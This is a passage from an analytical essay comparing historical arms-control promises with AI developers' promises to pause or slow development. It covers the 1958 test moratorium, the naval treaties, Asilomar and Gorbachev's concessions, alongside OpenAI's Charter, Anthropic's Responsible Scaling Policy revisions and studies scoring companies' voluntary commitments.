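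Khrushchev called inspection a cover for spying. He admitted in his memoirs that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". His refusal therefore hid Soviet weakness, but not necessarily secret tests. An AI developer might likewise turn away outside inspectors to hide that it is further behind than its investors think.

Meanwhile, the Soviet Union and the United States were weakening their promises not to test nuclear weapons. In August 1959 the Soviet Union said it would not resume testing until another country did, according to Time. In December Eisenhower (1959) declared in *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium* that the United States was free to resume testing but would give notice first. France, which had never joined the moratorium, tested its first bomb in February 1960. In May the Soviet Union shot down an American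 U-2 spy plane over its territory, which ended hopes of a treaty at that month's summit. By the summer of 1961 the two sides were threatening each other over Berlin.

Weapons research continued throughout the moratorium. Eisenhower had said that American laboratories would continue their work, and Soviet designers also kept working. On 26 July 1961, Khrushchev told McCloy that many inventions had accumulated and that the designers wanted to test them. He said of this pressure, "I have been able to counter this for the time being", according to the Soviet record of their meeting, *Record of a Conversation Between N. S. Khrushchev with J. McCloy* (1961), in the Wilson Center Digital Archive.

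This may already have been untrue. Khrushchev told scientists at a Kremlin meeting that same month that tests would resume, according to the American Institute of Physics' *Nuclear Testing & Conscience*. Only the physicist Andrei Sakharov openly objected. Histories of the Soviet bomb usually date the meeting to 10 July. If they are right, Khrushchev had decided more than two weeks before he told McCloy he was resisting.

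The Soviet Union announced on 30 August 1961 that it would resume nuclear testing. According to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*, American officials had already learned of the decision through intelligence channels and were drafting their reply. Time reported that the first explosion came 49 hours after the announcement, so preparations must have been well advanced. On 5 September Kennedy ordered underground tests. A US chronology published by ICAAD lists Soviet explosions of an estimated 30 and 50 megatons in October. The United States and the Soviet Union tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962, nearly as many as they and Britain had exploded in the atmosphere in the six years to 1958.

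The White House (1961) called the Soviet announcement "atomic blackmail". A week later Khrushchev told the Indian prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, that the tests were a necessary response to Western threats, according to the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Record of the Conversation of the Chairman of the Council of Ministers* (1961). The Soviet Union had held back from testing for almost three years, including eighteen months after the first French test gave it an excuse to resume, though it may have used the pause to prepare for the arms race. Khrushchev's restraint was probably sincere for most of that time, but his last assurances were probably not.

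The moratorium also shows a danger of pausing only one stage of development. Designs pile up during the pause, which increases the pressure to resume and lets whoever resumes first advance quickly. An AI pause that stopped large training runs but let researchers keep improving their methods would have the same weakness.

### What seven failures can show

This section includes these seven cases because a build-up of arms followed each call for restraint. They show how such calls fail, but not how often. If governments had made 100 such calls, someone looking for failures could have found the same seven whether 20 or 80 of the calls had failed.

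A later build-up is also a weak test of whether a call for disarmament was credible, because great powers add to their arsenals in most decades. Russia's rivals were arming before the tsar's call and would have continued without it.

Most of the callers here were behind, but this is a reason to suspect calls from countries that are behind only if such countries made a smaller share of the calls that succeeded. If they made 70 percent of the calls that failed and 35 percent of those that succeeded, learning that a caller was behind would double the odds of failure. If they made 70 percent of both, it would not change the odds.

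Zaidi and Dafoe caution that the 1946 episode is a single observation, and that one large shock could have produced a different result. They recommend studying how the participants formed their beliefs and made their decisions instead of relying on the outcome. The evidence is also uneven, because American files are far more open than Soviet ones. Without the defectors who revealed the Soviet biological weapons programme, the treaty banning such weapons might still appear to have worked.

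However, a few failures are enough to disprove a general rule. The Soviet biological programme shows that a government can sign a treaty without intending to comply, and the test moratorium shows that a rival who resumes racing may have meant to stop.

The cases also suggest that no single remedy would have prevented all these failures. Inspectors with a right of entry might have exposed the Soviet biological weapons programme years earlier, but they could not have saved the 1946 negotiations, because the United States and the Soviet Union disagreed about who should disarm first.

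## When did promises of restraint hold?

Some governments have given up weapons they could have kept, and in 1974 a group of competing scientists gave up experiments they were eager to do. The table covers five such cases, using the same questions as for the failed promises.

| Restraint | Position of whoever proposed it | What they gave up | Could others check? | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
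| Naval powers, 1922 | United States: strongest economy | Battleships, built and unfinished | Yes, since large ships are hard to hide | Until the end of 1936 |
| United States, 1969 | Ahead | Biological weapons, but not defensive research | Only in part | No known breach |
| Geneticists, 1974 | Leaders in their field | Two types of experiment | Mostly, through publications | Seven months |
| Soviet Union, 1987 | Ahead in the missiles concerned | All its medium-range missiles based on land | Yes, through inspectors | About 20 years, by the American account |
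| Soviet Union, 1988 | Ahead in troops and tanks in Europe | 500,000 troops | Yes, through foreign observers | Withdrawals began in 1989 |

### A renunciation that cost little

On 25 November 1969 President Nixon ended the American programme to develop biological weapons for attack. His order, in the State Department's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), renounced both lethal and incapacitating germs. It allowed defensive research to continue and told the Pentagon to recommend how to dispose of its stocks. According to Leitenberg, the United States destroyed the stocks in 1971 and 1972 and converted the facilities.

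The United States lost little by giving up biological weapons. It had thousands of nuclear weapons, and the same order kept its chemical weapons so that it could retaliate against a chemical attack. Germs are slow and unpredictable, so they added little to that arsenal, and a nuclear power had good reason to discourage a cheap weapon that poorer countries could copy. The National Security Archive, a research group at George Washington University, finds it remarkable that neither Nixon nor his adviser Henry Kissinger mentions the decision in his memoirs. They may not have considered it much of a sacrifice.

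Nixon's position differed from those of the sincere caller and the opportunist in the payoff example. If a weapon is worth less to a country than it costs, the country does better without it whatever its rival does. A rival who knows this can safely believe the country's promise, but has no reason to promise restraint in return, because the country will hold back anyway.

The Soviet Union expanded its own germ weapons programme two years later. Until then it had been so unproductive that, according to one of its scientists, the military considered closing it. Zilinskas largely credits its revival to Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the Soviet leadership and could argue that the Pentagon was likely to use genetic engineering to create new germs. Nixon's order did little to disprove this. In public he described the remaining American work as measures such as immunization, but the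 secret order also allowed research into the offensive uses of germs where defence required it. A foreign observer would have struggled to tell such research from a weapons programme.

Similarly, when an AI developer promises to give up a line of research it already thought unpromising, its rivals can believe the promise and still have no reason to give up that research themselves.

### What changed minds about Gorbachev

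Mikhail Gorbachev, who became Soviet leader in March 1985, stopped Soviet nuclear tests that summer and invited the United States to do the same. According to Time, the Reagan administration dismissed the offer as a propaganda ploy but began to listen in December, when Gorbachev wrote that he would welcome American inspectors if both countries stopped testing. This was a large concession, because the Soviet government had once haggled over three inspections a year.

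The United States kept testing nuclear weapons during the Soviet moratorium. When Gorbachev extended the moratorium again in August 1986, analysts at the FBIS (1986), the US government service that monitored foreign broadcasts, thought he was mainly appealing to Reagan's critics in the West. The Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987, after pausing alone for about a year and a half.

The United States had reasons to distrust the Soviet Union. In the State Department's *National Security Decision Directive 260*, Reagan correctly accused it of breaking the ban on biological weapons. He also accused it of breaking other agreements, and of probably breaking a treaty that limited the size of underground nuclear tests.

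In January 1986 Gorbachev proposed abolishing all nuclear weapons by 2000, a genuine offer based on a plan its drafters had intended as a bluff. The National Security Archive's *Soviet nuclear abolition proposal in January 1986 welcomed by Reagan* (2016) recounts that these officials thought the Americans would almost certainly refuse, and that if they accepted, the Soviet Union would benefit from its larger conventional forces. Gorbachev thought Reagan might agree, and by adopting his generals' draft he trapped them into supporting deep cuts.

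Reagan's advisers were divided too. The defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, called the plan propagandistic, while the secretary of state, George Shultz, wanted to engage with it. Reagan wrote in his diary that the United States should endorse the goal and start discussing specifics, which would expose the plan if it was only a stunt. In his formal reply, he took up only the proposal to eliminate medium-range missiles. This let the United States test a doubtful offer at low risk, by seeing how the Soviet Union responded on one kind of weapon before risking anything on the others.

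The result was the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of December 1987, which banned land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Savranskaya and Blanton's *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF* describes the treaty as all the Soviets could salvage from the abolition plan. By 1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 of the banned missiles and the United States 846. Inspectors from each country watched the other destroy its missiles, visited bases at short notice and kept a permanent post outside one of the other's missile plants.

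The inspections ended in 2001 after 13 years, as planned. The United States later accused Russia of testing a forbidden missile from about 2008, and left the treaty in 2019. Russia denied the charge. The alleged breach came only after the inspections had stopped, though one case cannot prove that they had been holding Russia back.

Yarhi-Milo, in *In the Eye of the Beholder*, used declassified records to investigate how American officials judged Soviet intentions. She compared three explanations: officials looked at Soviet military strength, they looked at Soviet actions that involved sacrifice or risk, or different observers noticed different things. In the third explanation, leaders respond to vivid personal experience and to whatever fits their existing beliefs, while intelligence agencies rely on what they are trained to measure.

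She doesn't consider Gorbachev's proposals of 1985 and 1986 costly signals, because they required too little sacrifice. He sacrificed more later, when he accepted unequal cuts in the INF Treaty, withdrew from Afghanistan and set out to reform the Soviet political system. Reagan and Shultz began to change their minds in 1987, largely because of the missile concession. They became convinced in 1988, when the first troops left Afghanistan and Gorbachev proposed competitive elections and independent courts. After visiting Moscow that May, Reagan said that his phrase "evil empire" belonged to another era.

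But Reagan also repeatedly said that his private talks with Gorbachev at four summits had persuaded him of Gorbachev's good faith, even though Gorbachev gave up nothing by talking. The talks and the concessions happened over the same three years, so it is hard to say how much each contributed. Kydd's theory of reassurance can explain why the concessions mattered, but not the effect of Reagan coming to like Gorbachev.

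The intelligence agencies were slower to respond because they were counting weapons. They thought the INF Treaty left the Soviet Union just as able to fight a nuclear war. In December 1988 Gorbachev told the United Nations that he would cut 500,000 troops within two years and withdraw forces from Eastern Europe. But Yarhi-Milo found that American estimates of the military balance did not change until late 1989, after the withdrawals had begun.

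These cuts cannot explain why Reagan changed his mind, because he had already done so. They also left room for doubt. The Heritage Foundation's *Responding to the Gorbachev Announcement* put total Soviet strength at 5,096,000, which made the cut about a tenth. It also noted that the pool of eligible recruits was shrinking anyway. Even after the cuts, Soviet conventional forces in Europe would be larger than NATO's. Some officials under the new president, George H. W. Bush, suspected Gorbachev of trying to divide the United States from its allies, according to the Center for History and New Media's *National Intelligence Council Memorandum, Status of Soviet Unilateral Withdrawals*.

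The Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1988) reported that the Soviet general staff tried to answer such doubts by letting foreign observers and journalists watch the troops leave. The Western public needed less convincing. In documents released by the National Security Archive (2018), Italian officials complained that people's fading fear of the Soviet Union would make it harder to maintain defence spending.

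Doubting a sincere call for restraint can also do harm. Bush had said he would need a little time to review the issues, and the National Security Archive argues that the delay lost at least a year of possible arms reductions.

### Fourteen years without a battleship race

On 12 November 1921 the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened a naval conference in Washington by naming the ships he wanted to scrap. The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later* describes the other delegations' surprise. Hughes offered to give up about 846,000 tons of American ships, many still under construction, and asked Britain to give up about 583,000 tons and Japan about 449,000. The United States offered the largest cuts even though it was best able to win the naval arms race, and anyone could see whether it followed through.

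The treaty of February 1922 fixed the battleship fleets of the United States, Britain and Japan in the ratio 5:5:3, with smaller shares for France and Italy. Most signatories then scrapped many battleships, according to the U.S. Navy.

Japan accepted a smaller fleet because it expected to do worse in a race. An encyclopaedia article, *Washington Naval Treaty*, puts Japan's battleship fleet at 55 percent of the size of America's when the talks began, and its GDP at 18 percent of America's. The treaty allowed Japan 60 percent of the American fleet. If both countries had spent the same share of GDP on new battleships, Japan would have built fewer than one for every five American ones. According to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*, Japan's chief delegate, Katō Tomosaburō, also saw that a smaller American fleet would be less of a threat in the Pacific.

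The 1922 limits on battleships held, and in 1930 the three largest navies agreed to scrap more battleships and build no replacements until the end of 1936 (NavWeaps, *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*). But the 1922 treaty had not limited the number of cruisers, destroyers or submarines (Naval History and Heritage Command, *Washington Naval Treaty*), so the navies competed in cruisers until the 1930 agreement covered those as well. A pause on large AI training runs could similarly push developers towards whatever it left out.

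In December 1934, Japan gave the two years' notice that the treaty required for withdrawal at the end of 1936, the earliest date allowed. It was still much poorer than the United States, so Katō's argument still applied, but he had died in 1923 and officers who resented the ratio had gained control of naval policy. This is the type shift problem that Patell and Guest describe.

The other navies had two years' notice to prepare, but they were not very worried. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, American and British leaders were sure they could win a race. The Institute cites the historian Stephen Pelz's view that the race ended at Pearl Harbor.

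### Scientists who stopped for seven months

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species, a technique called recombinant DNA. Paul Berg, one of its pioneers, and ten colleagues published a letter in July 1974 asking scientists everywhere to postpone some of this work. Other scientists protested, but the pause was "universally observed", according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

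In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues asked for a halt to only two types of experiment, until scientists had tried to evaluate the hazards. Laboratories could continue nearly all other work. The first type would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the second would put DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, into bacteria.

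The pause on some recombinant DNA experiments was also short. In February 1975, about 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California to decide whether to end it, and they agreed on safety rules under which most of the work could resume. A scientist who waited therefore lost at most seven months, and lost little ground to competitors who were waiting too.

Those who asked for the pause had a lot to lose by it. Berg, Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who all signed the letter, had done much of the work that created the field. Their own laboratories wanted to do the postponed experiments, so the pause delayed their work as well as their rivals'.

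Scientists would also have struggled to benefit from breaking the pause. They compete for credit, which they get by publishing, so anyone who broke the pause would have had to reveal that they had. Colleagues who had waited would have reviewed the paper and that scientist's next grant application. An AI company can benefit without publishing, because it can train a model in secret, use it to speed up its own research and announce only the resulting product.

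There was also little money at stake yet. *Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975) reported that nobody had found a practical application for the new techniques, though it expected important ones. Stanford had applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's method in November 1974, during the pause, and in 1976 Boyer co-founded Genentech, a company built on it. Anyone calling for a pause in 1977 would have had to contend with investors. By then even Berg was less sure of his decision. According to Distillations, he told an interviewer that it had been right at the time, but that he didn't know what he would do if he had to choose again.

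The claim that the moratorium was "universally observed" can only cover laboratories whose work other scientists could see. The Soviet Union was then setting up its secret programme to use the same techniques in weapons, and Berg's colleagues would not have known if Soviet biologists did any of the postponed experiments that winter.

### Do treaties restrain countries or attract the restrained?

Most countries that join an arms treaty comply with it, but many of them may never have wanted the weapons. Suppose 80 of 100 countries have no interest in nuclear weapons, and all 80 sign a treaty against them. The other 20 do not sign, and ten of them start weapons programmes. Half of the non-members and none of the members are seeking nuclear weapons, even though the treaty has not changed any country's behaviour.

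A fairer test compares countries that, before they could join the treaty, were equally tempted to start programmes. Suppose ten of the 20 tempted countries sign and two of those start programmes, while five of the ten that do not sign start them. If the two groups were otherwise alike, the treaty may have kept about three countries from starting programmes.

Researchers have mostly tested whether promises of restraint hold by studying the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which came into force in 1970 and now covers almost every country. The political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu reviewed the statistical work in 2016. *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that six of the 13 studies they counted linked the treaty to less proliferation, while seven found mixed results or no significant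 relationship.

Fuhrmann and Lupu tried to account for countries choosing whether to join the treaty, and still found that members were less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. But researchers can only estimate how tempted a country was, usually from factors such as its rivalries, its wealth and the other treaties it has signed. A government may join because it has already privately given up on the bomb, and the treaty would then get credit for that earlier decision. It is also hard to compare members with non-members because so few countries are outside the treaty.

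The record of individual members is also inconclusive. CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* notes that only North Korea has withdrawn, and that no country has built a nuclear weapon while subject to the treaty and its inspections. It suggests that the treaty might work because inspections deter cheating and domestic politics helps keep governments compliant. But Iraq was a member throughout the 1980s while it secretly tried to build a bomb, and how far it had got was exposed only after its defeat in the 1991 Gulf War.

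Countries that sign the treaty are more likely to comply with it, whether it restrains them or merely attracts countries that would have shown restraint anyway. A rival deciding whether to believe a pledge may not need to know which is true at first, but the difference matters when circumstances change. A country that signed because it did not want the weapon may start to want it, and a treaty that never restrained anyone will not stop it. The same worry applies to AI developers that pledge to go slowly while they have little to gain by speeding up.

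### What set these cases apart

In all five cases where restraint held, the party that proposed it was strong in what it wanted to limit and gave some of it up early. In the failed cases, most of those calling for restraint were behind. But Britain was ahead in 1913, and Germany still refused Churchill's naval holiday. Germany was reportedly ready that year to accept a British superiority of 60 percent, or 1.6 to 1, and Japan accepted 1.67 to 1 in 1922, so pride alone doesn't explain the refusal. Hughes offered a fixed ratio and a list of ships, whereas Churchill offered a delay with exceptions.

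When promises of restraint held, rivals could usually see whether they were being kept. This cannot be essential, since Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons has lasted without anyone having a right to inspect American laboratories. It is also not enough, because Japan abandoned the naval limits openly. Rivals who see a breach coming have time to respond, but the reasons for the breach remain.

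Some of the promises lasted because keeping them took little sacrifice. Nixon gave up weapons that were nearly useless to the United States, and the geneticists lost a few months. But the Soviet Union saw value in the same weapons and broke its promise to give them up. The promises that are easiest to keep may also be the least persuasive. Nixon's didn't stop the Soviet expansion, while the concessions that won Reagan over required Gorbachev to give up a great deal.

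Economic strain gave Japan in 1922 and the Soviet Union in the 1980s a lasting reason to hold back. Russia was under similar strain in 1898 but adopted a new gun two years later. Short, narrow promises such as the geneticists' are easier to keep, but the nuclear test moratorium of 1958 also began as a one-year halt to one activity, and it ended in a burst of tests.

Gorbachev's concessions are the best evidence that a rival can become trustworthy, but only on the weapons those concessions covered. Leitenberg reports that in November 1986 the Soviet leadership discussed destroying its stocks of biological weapons while keeping the rest of the programme. A year later Gorbachev signed a treaty that let American inspectors live beside a Soviet missile plant. An AI company that lets outsiders test its finished models could likewise be hiding how fast it is training the next ones.

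## Have AI developers kept their earlier promises?

By mid-2026, AI developers had broken few of their promises outright. More often, they had rewritten a promise before it required anything difficult, or worded it so loosely that nobody could tell whether they were keeping it. Rivals can start with this record when deciding whether to believe the developers' September 2026 calls to pause or slow AI.

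### Musk, the pause letter and xAI

Elon Musk was one of the best-known signatories of the Future of Life Institute's letter of 22 March 2023, which asked for a six-month pause. He had set up his own AI company 13 days earlier. IndustryWeek's *Elon Musk Forms X.AI Artificial Intelligence Company* (2023) reported in April that a Nevada filing listed him as a director of X.AI Corporation, founded on 9 March. He announced the company publicly in July and released its first model in November.

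Musk broke no promise, because the letter was a request and no developer agreed to it. Even if every developer had agreed, he could have carried on, because the letter covered only systems more powerful than GPT-4 and xAI, then two weeks old, could not train one. A pause on those terms would have stopped OpenAI and given xAI six months to catch up. Fortune's *Elon Musk gets testy on the stand* (2026) reports that the judge in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI told his lawyers that he was creating a company "in the exact same space" despite the risks he cited.

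Musk's signature on the pause letter is weak evidence of what he wanted, though founding xAI does not prove that he was insincere. The signatures of the many academics who also signed are stronger evidence, because they had no competing company to protect. Musk could have given rivals stronger evidence by offering to freeze xAI at whatever level it had reached.

OpenAI may have come close to complying with the open letter's call for a pause by accident. Altman said in April 2023 that the company was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time. A rival that saw no large training run that summer therefore could not have concluded that the letter had persuaded anyone.

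### OpenAI's offer to step aside

OpenAI made a much more drastic promise in its Charter, first published in April 2018 (Willison, 2026). The Charter concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development might become a race with no time for safety precautions. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it wrote, "we commit to stop competing with and start assisting this project". A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the project succeeding within two years.

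Nobody has tested this promise, and it is hard to see how a rival could invoke it. OpenAI judges whether the other project has the right values, is careful enough and is likely enough to succeed, and would then negotiate the details case by case. If each judgement independently had a 70 percent chance of favouring the rival, all three would favour it only 34 percent of the time. OpenAI would also make these judgements when it had the most to lose by stepping aside.

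The promise gained some official backing in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its business into a new kind of for-profit company. Delaware's attorney general agreed not to object on condition that the company use the Charter's principles to carry out its mission, according to Delaware News (2025). A lawyer in her office called the Charter "one of the key concessions", according to the campaign group Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025). But the group also points out that the promise isn't legally binding because it isn't in the company's certificate of incorporation.

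Six months later, Altman (2026) published a new statement of OpenAI's principles, *Our principles*, that left out the promise. The Charter was still on OpenAI's website in August, and Delaware's condition still referred to it, so Desmarais (2026) goes too far in concluding, in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, that OpenAI would no longer step aside. Altman wrote that OpenAI had to be ready to update its positions as it learned and would be transparent about when and why its principles changed, but he did not explain why the promise was left out.

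He also expects periods when OpenAI will need to work with governments and other developers to solve serious problems "before proceeding further". An expectation is weaker than the Charter's commitment, but this one could apply even when no rival is close to AGI. Not For Private Gain (2026) has since asked OpenAI to confirm that it still stands by the older promise and to describe how it would carry it out.

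### A fifth of the computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team to work out how people could control AI much smarter than themselves. The company promised to devote 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then to the problem over the next four years. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power, and people familiar with its work told reporters that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips.

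OpenAI probably broke its promise to devote a fifth of its 2023 computing supply to alignment research over four years, but it can still deny this. It set no yearly schedule and published no record of the computing power used, the four years do not end until mid-2027, and it could count alignment research by other teams. The promise was also becoming easier to keep. If OpenAI's computing power had doubled every year, a fifth of its 2023 supply would have been only 2.5 percent of the total three years later.

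Keeping the pledge would have slowed OpenAI slightly, because computing power spent on safety research cannot be used at the same time to train a stronger model. But the pledge was mainly a promise to do more safety work, and OpenAI could have kept it while still racing to build stronger models.

### The first Claude

Anthropic's delay in releasing its chatbot, Claude, was one of the more persuasive acts of restraint in these years, though the company had not promised it. Anthropic had a working version in 2022 but released it only in March 2023, more than three months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. CSET's report that year treated the delay as a costly signal, because Anthropic had given up an early start with customers to avoid speeding up the AI race.

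The report compared OpenAI's releases unfavourably with a competitor's restraint. One of its authors, Helen Toner, sat on OpenAI's board, and Altman complained that she had damaged the company. In November 2023 the board dismissed him, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. He returned within five days, and Toner left the board. It is uncertain how much the report contributed to these events, but they show that a developer may resent praise for a competitor's restraint enough to fight over it.

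Anthropic's delay may reveal little about its intentions, because a sacrifice is evidence of a company's intentions only to the extent that the company expected to make it. In hindsight Anthropic seems to have given up a lot, given how many users ChatGPT won. But few people in 2022 foresaw how popular chatbots would become, so Anthropic may have thought it was giving up little. It also stopped holding back after a rival had gone first, which a company might do whether its calls to slow down were sincere or opportunistic.

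### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic made the most specific promise to pause, in its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023. The policy required stronger safeguards for models with more dangerous abilities. If a model could help people make biological weapons, for example, Anthropic would have to protect it better against theft and misuse. Anthropic wrote that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its models improved faster than its safeguards, as PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* recounts.

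Anthropic has revised its *Responsible Scaling Policy* eight times since then. The table, based on the policy's changelog, lists the changes that most affect whether and when Anthropic would pause.

| Version | Date | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Keeps the pledge; replaces fixed tests with an overall judgement, and allows six months between assessments instead of three |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | Adds new danger thresholds; drops a promise to define the tests for each level in advance |
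| 2.2 | May 2025 | Narrows the list of insiders whom security must be able to stop |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | Drops the promise to pause regardless of rivals |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | States that Anthropic remains free to pause in other cases |
| 3.2 | April 2026 | Lets the trust that oversees Anthropic request outside reviews |
| 3.3 | May 2026 | Redefines the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons |
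| 3.4 | July 2026 | Clarifies when AI research counts as automated |

Anthropic's basic pledge remained in its policy until 2026. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) and its May 2025 version both describe a "public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

Anthropic broke some of its smaller promises. Its review of its first year under the policy found that it had finished one round of tests three days late and had run others without some basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. In one field, it had not designed the tests to establish the safety margin it had promised. Anthropic disclosed all this itself and judged the risk minimal. It then doubled the time allowed between tests, arguing that rushing made them worse, and dropped the fixed margin because nobody yet knew how to measure it. Both reasons are plausible,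 but in both cases Anthropic closed the gap by relaxing the promise.

Anthropic made the May 2025 revision in the same month that it first put its stricter safeguards into effect. The new wording no longer required those safeguards to stop sophisticated insiders or employees working for a foreign state. Anthropic argued that few employees could steal a model, and that the danger of biological weapons came mainly from large numbers of users. It may have been right, but a rival has reason to trust a promise less when the developer makes it easier to keep just as it falls due.

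In February 2026 Anthropic gave up the pledge itself. It now separates what it will do regardless of its rivals from its recommendations for the whole industry, and it wrote of those recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits it to delay its most capable models in two situations. If it is clearly well ahead, it will wait until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor near the frontier is containing the risk, it will wait until its own safeguards are as good as theirs.

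Anthropic (2026) said that it often could not tell whether a model had crossed a threshold, that American politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth, and that one company might be unable to provide the highest levels of protection alone. It cited a finding by the research organisation RAND that security against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible". Its underlying argument was that if one developer paused while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace. Anthropic also cited "heightened competition" in a statement to Business Insider, according to Firstpost.

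The payoff example supports part of this defence. Even a developer that sincerely calls for a pause does better by racing if its rival races, so a well-informed rival already had reason to doubt that Anthropic would pause alone for long. On this view, the company replaced a promise that was never fully credible with one it has more reason to keep.

Critics reply that Anthropic had not presented the promise that way. One reader discussing *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the forum LessWrong recalled that employees had never described the policy as depending on other companies, and called the change "massive". Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of the policy, defends it in a post of the same title on the Effective Altruism Forum. He points out that Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise its key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. But he concedes that people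 could easily have thought Anthropic was binding itself, and that the company was responsible for that impression.

On the public evidence, Anthropic changed its promise to pause before the promise applied, though perhaps not long before. On 10 February it announced that its newest model had not crossed the threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that this was becoming harder to be sure of. It published the rewritten promise 14 days later. The timing looks suspicious, but the main new requirement Anthropic described for that threshold was a written case that it had dealt with the risk of a model pursuing its own goals, and it had published a report on that risk on 10 February. Anthropic also wrote that it had not yet faced the situation in which it would be pausing alone.

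Anthropic's remaining commitments to delay cover only models that cross its threshold for automated research, which is meant to capture a dramatic acceleration. In the July 2026 revision, Anthropic decided that a model would not cross the threshold if AI tools doubled the pace of research but other obstacles halved it, so that capabilities improved as fast as before. That is a reasonable definition of an acceleration, but it could let AI take over a large share of Anthropic's research without triggering any commitment to slow down.

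Anthropic can still pause voluntarily, and in November 2026 it announced a six-week delay to a new model (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). It has also met some of the nonbinding goals it introduced with the rewrite, though these goals concern safety work, not the speed of development. For example, according to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), it finished an automated system for finding ways around its safeguards almost three months early.

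### Safeguards that depend on rivals

OpenAI and Google DeepMind have included similar exceptions in their safety frameworks. Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI may relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment and judge that it will not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm. Google DeepMind warned in its February 2025 framework that its adoption of the safeguards may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones.

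These clauses differ in what happens when nobody knows how careful rivals are. Under OpenAI's, the company keeps its safeguards in place until it has confirmed that a rival is being careless. Under Anthropic's, a company that is not clearly ahead has to delay only if it has strong evidence that all its competitors are being careful. Rivals seldom have such evidence about each other, so OpenAI's clause is stricter on paper. However, if Anthropic goes ahead largely because others are creating the same risks, its board and the trust must explicitly approve the decision.

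Any of these clauses can let one company's carelessness spread to the rest. If one developer drops a safeguard, a second may do the same without breaking its own policy, and a third then has two reasons to follow. Fear spreads in a similar way in Baliga and Sjöström's model of an arms race.

In May 2026, OpenAI published a second framework to comply with California's AI safety law and a European code of practice. OpenAI can be penalized under the Californian law for breaking this framework. Not For Private Gain calls it a watered-down version of the Preparedness Framework because it omits the commitment to stop developing a model that reaches a critical level of danger, and largely covers only models released outside the company. The new framework does not cancel the older one, but rivals can see that OpenAI did not include stopping development among the promises it was willing to risk a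 fine for.

OpenAI's safeguards have delayed some releases. Zico Kolter, who chairs its board's safety committee, testified in the lawsuit between Musk and Altman that the committee had formally asked the company to delay two models, and that nobody had resisted. The testimony that Not For Private Gain quotes does not include the dates or reasons, so outsiders cannot tell how much OpenAI lost by delaying.

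### Scoring the promises

Individual cases get attention because something went wrong, so it helps to look at every company that made the same promise. Wang, Huang and colleagues scored 16 companies on the eight voluntary commitments they made to the White House from 2023 onwards. The researchers divided each commitment into specific actions and gave credit for those they could confirm from public information. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, but the average was 52 to 54 percent, depending on the version of the study.

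The companies did worst on protecting their models from theft. According to *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, the average score was 17 percent and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero, so the other five averaged about 54 percent. The study could measure only what companies disclosed, so a zero may mean that a company had poor security or that it published nothing about it. None of the eight commitments involved slowing down, so even OpenAI's score of 83 percent is not evidence that it would keep a promise to do so.

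At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below limits they had set. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed the twelve frameworks that companies had published against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. They measure the quality of the frameworks, not whether companies follow them, and a company that published a weak framework still kept its promise to publish one. Each company also sets its own limits, so it can avoid ever having to stop by setting them high. Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* pointed out that the United States had no binding rules at the time to ensure that companies followed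 through.

Neither study compares the companies that made promises with similar ones that did not. Research on the chemical industry has made this kind of comparison. After a gas leak at an American-owned plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, the American chemical manufacturers' association required its members to follow a code of environmental and safety practices called Responsible Care. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) used public records of toxic emissions to compare members with other chemical companies. Members did not improve faster than the others, and appear to have improved more slowly.

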